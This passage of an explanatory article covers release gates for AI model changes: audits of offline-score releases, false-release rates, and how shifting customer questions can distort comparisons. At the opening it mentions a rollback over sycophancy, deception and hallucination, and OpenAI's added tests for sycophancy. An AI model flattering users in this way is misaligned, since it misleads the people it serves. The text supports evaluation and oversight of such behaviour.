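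After the rollback, OpenAI said it would let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality block a launch. It committed to stopping a release based on proxy measurements or testers' judgements, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers. The announcement sets no numerical thresholds, so people still have to decide how serious a problem must be to stop a release. The support company could make these decisions more consistent by naming two reviewers who can each stop a stage, and requiring a written reason from anyone who overrules them.

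### Missing outcomes under a working gate

A gate that works well can eventually make it impossible to check whether it still works. Suppose the support company has enough past A/B tests to use Schultzberg's rule. From then on, the company measures outcomes only for changes with middling offline scores, because the rule releases or drops the others without an A/B test.

If engineers discover a style of answer that the judge scores higher but customers find no more useful, offline scores rise and more changes pass the release threshold without an A/B test. The A/B tests still run on middle-range changes may look the same as before. Schultzberg proves that their results are compatible with any false-release rate, from zero to 100%, among changes above the threshold.

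He simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each round and releases about 19 based on their offline scores alone. From the seventh round, a larger true offline gain predicted a better outcome only up to two points. Beyond that, each extra point lowered the expected outcome by 0.08 points. The false-release rate rose from about 6% to 31%, exceeding the company's limit of 10%. About six releases per round failed to help users or harmed them.

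A monitor that watched the remaining A/B tests detected the change in only 1.7% of runs. This was lower than its false alarm rate before the change (4.7%), so it was useless for this purpose.

Random audits reduce the problem by measuring outcomes for some of the changes that the gate would release on the offline score alone. When Schultzberg audited 40% of these changes, the monitor detected the broken link in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 rounds. After the break, the company made 23 harmful releases per run on average, compared with 59 without audits.

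He also tried using the audit results to update the release formula, without an alarm. This led to 31 harmful releases per run, and the false-release rate rose to 36%. After the break, no threshold on the offline score could have brought the rate below 21%. The company has to go back to A/B testing every change of that kind until it finds a better measure.

### How many audits are enough

The number of audits needed depends on how large a failure the company wants to detect. In Schultzberg's example, released changes should improve the resolution rate by an average of 0.38 points. Suppose each audit measures this improvement with a standard error of 0.3 points, and the true effects vary around their predicted values as his model assumes. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, the company needs about six audits for an 80% chance of detecting that the average gain has disappeared, and about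 24 for the same chance of detecting that it has halved.

In the simulation, auditing 40% of 19 releases for 3.5 rounds means about 27 audits. That is realistic for a very large technology company, but not for a support team that considers two changes a month. If 14% of the team's changes qualify for release on the offline score alone, it makes about three such releases a year. Even if it audited all of them, six audits would take two years and 24 would take more than seven.

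A small company should therefore audit all of these releases. The audit doesn't have to delay them, because most customers can receive the new version while a random 5% stay on the old one. With 100,000 conversations a week, the audit takes about three and a half weeks to reach a standard error of 0.3 points, plus a week for the last customers' outcomes. The offline score still lets most customers get the improvement earlier, but it no longer replaces the audit.

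If the company doesn't audit every change, it has to choose which ones to audit at random. If managers choose the changes that worry them, the results will make the gate look worse than it is, and if they choose their favourites, it will look better. Teams can make the gate less reliable by revising a change until it just passes the threshold. If most changes end up just above the threshold, the false-release rate in Schultzberg's example rises from about 5% towards the 10% limit.

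Auditing only released changes doesn't reveal good changes that the gate wrongly rejected. To estimate how often this happens, the company would have to release some rejected changes to a small share of customers. It can reasonably exclude changes that failed because of a serious risk, such as unauthorised refunds, but the estimate then covers only the other rejected changes.

The same method works for individual answers. Each week, staff can grade a random sample of the answers that skip human review. The drift measure missed the wrong answers about the shorter return period, but graders who knew the new policy would almost certainly have found some of them in a sample of 100 from the top confidence band.

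### When customers adapt to the new version

Even a random audit can be hard to interpret, because a better assistant may attract harder questions. *When Both Sides Adapt* gives an example in which two groups of 100 people ask an AI model to write a routine email. Both the old and the new model produce a usable email 90% of the time, but the new one's emails are more often excellent. People who receive an excellent email then ask for help with a difficult one, people who receive an ordinary one ask for another routine email, and the rest give up:

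| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine emails | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult emails | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests: routine / difficult | 80 / 10 | 10 / 80 |
| Success on second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average over both rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

The new model is at least as good on both kinds of email, but its overall success rate is lower. In an audit, the support company could wrongly conclude from a result like this that groundedness is no longer linked to resolved cases, and roll back the better version.

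To avoid this, the company can split the difference in outcome into two parts. It first uses the new version's results on each topic to calculate how that version would have done on the old version's mix of questions. The difference between that figure and the old version's actual result comes from the change in version, and the rest comes from the change in the mix. This works only if the topics are narrow enough. If customers start asking harder billing questions, a single category for billing will hide the shift.

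The paper also shows when a change in the mix of questions can't reverse the ranking. Suppose billing questions rise by five percentage points and parcel questions fall by the same amount. If the new version resolves 90% of parcel questions and 70% of billing questions, this shift can lower its resolution rate by at most one point (0.05 × 20). A new version that gains more than one point on the old mix will still come out ahead in a live test. But Schultzberg's released changes gain only 0.38 points on average, so a small shift in questions could reverse the result.

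Adaptation can also hide an improvement. Customers who have learned that the assistant can't handle billing disputes may not try again for months after it improves, so a four-week audit could find no benefit. Some teams discard the first weeks of a test to give customers time to adjust. That makes sense for measuring the long-term effect, but it also gives more weight to the period in which the two groups ask different questions.

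The support company can keep its 5% comparison group for several months and report resolved cases by topic as well as overall. It should also count the problems that customers take to its phone line. If customers on the new version bring more billing disputes to the assistant and fewer to the phone line, the assistant's resolution rate may fall while more customers get their problems solved.
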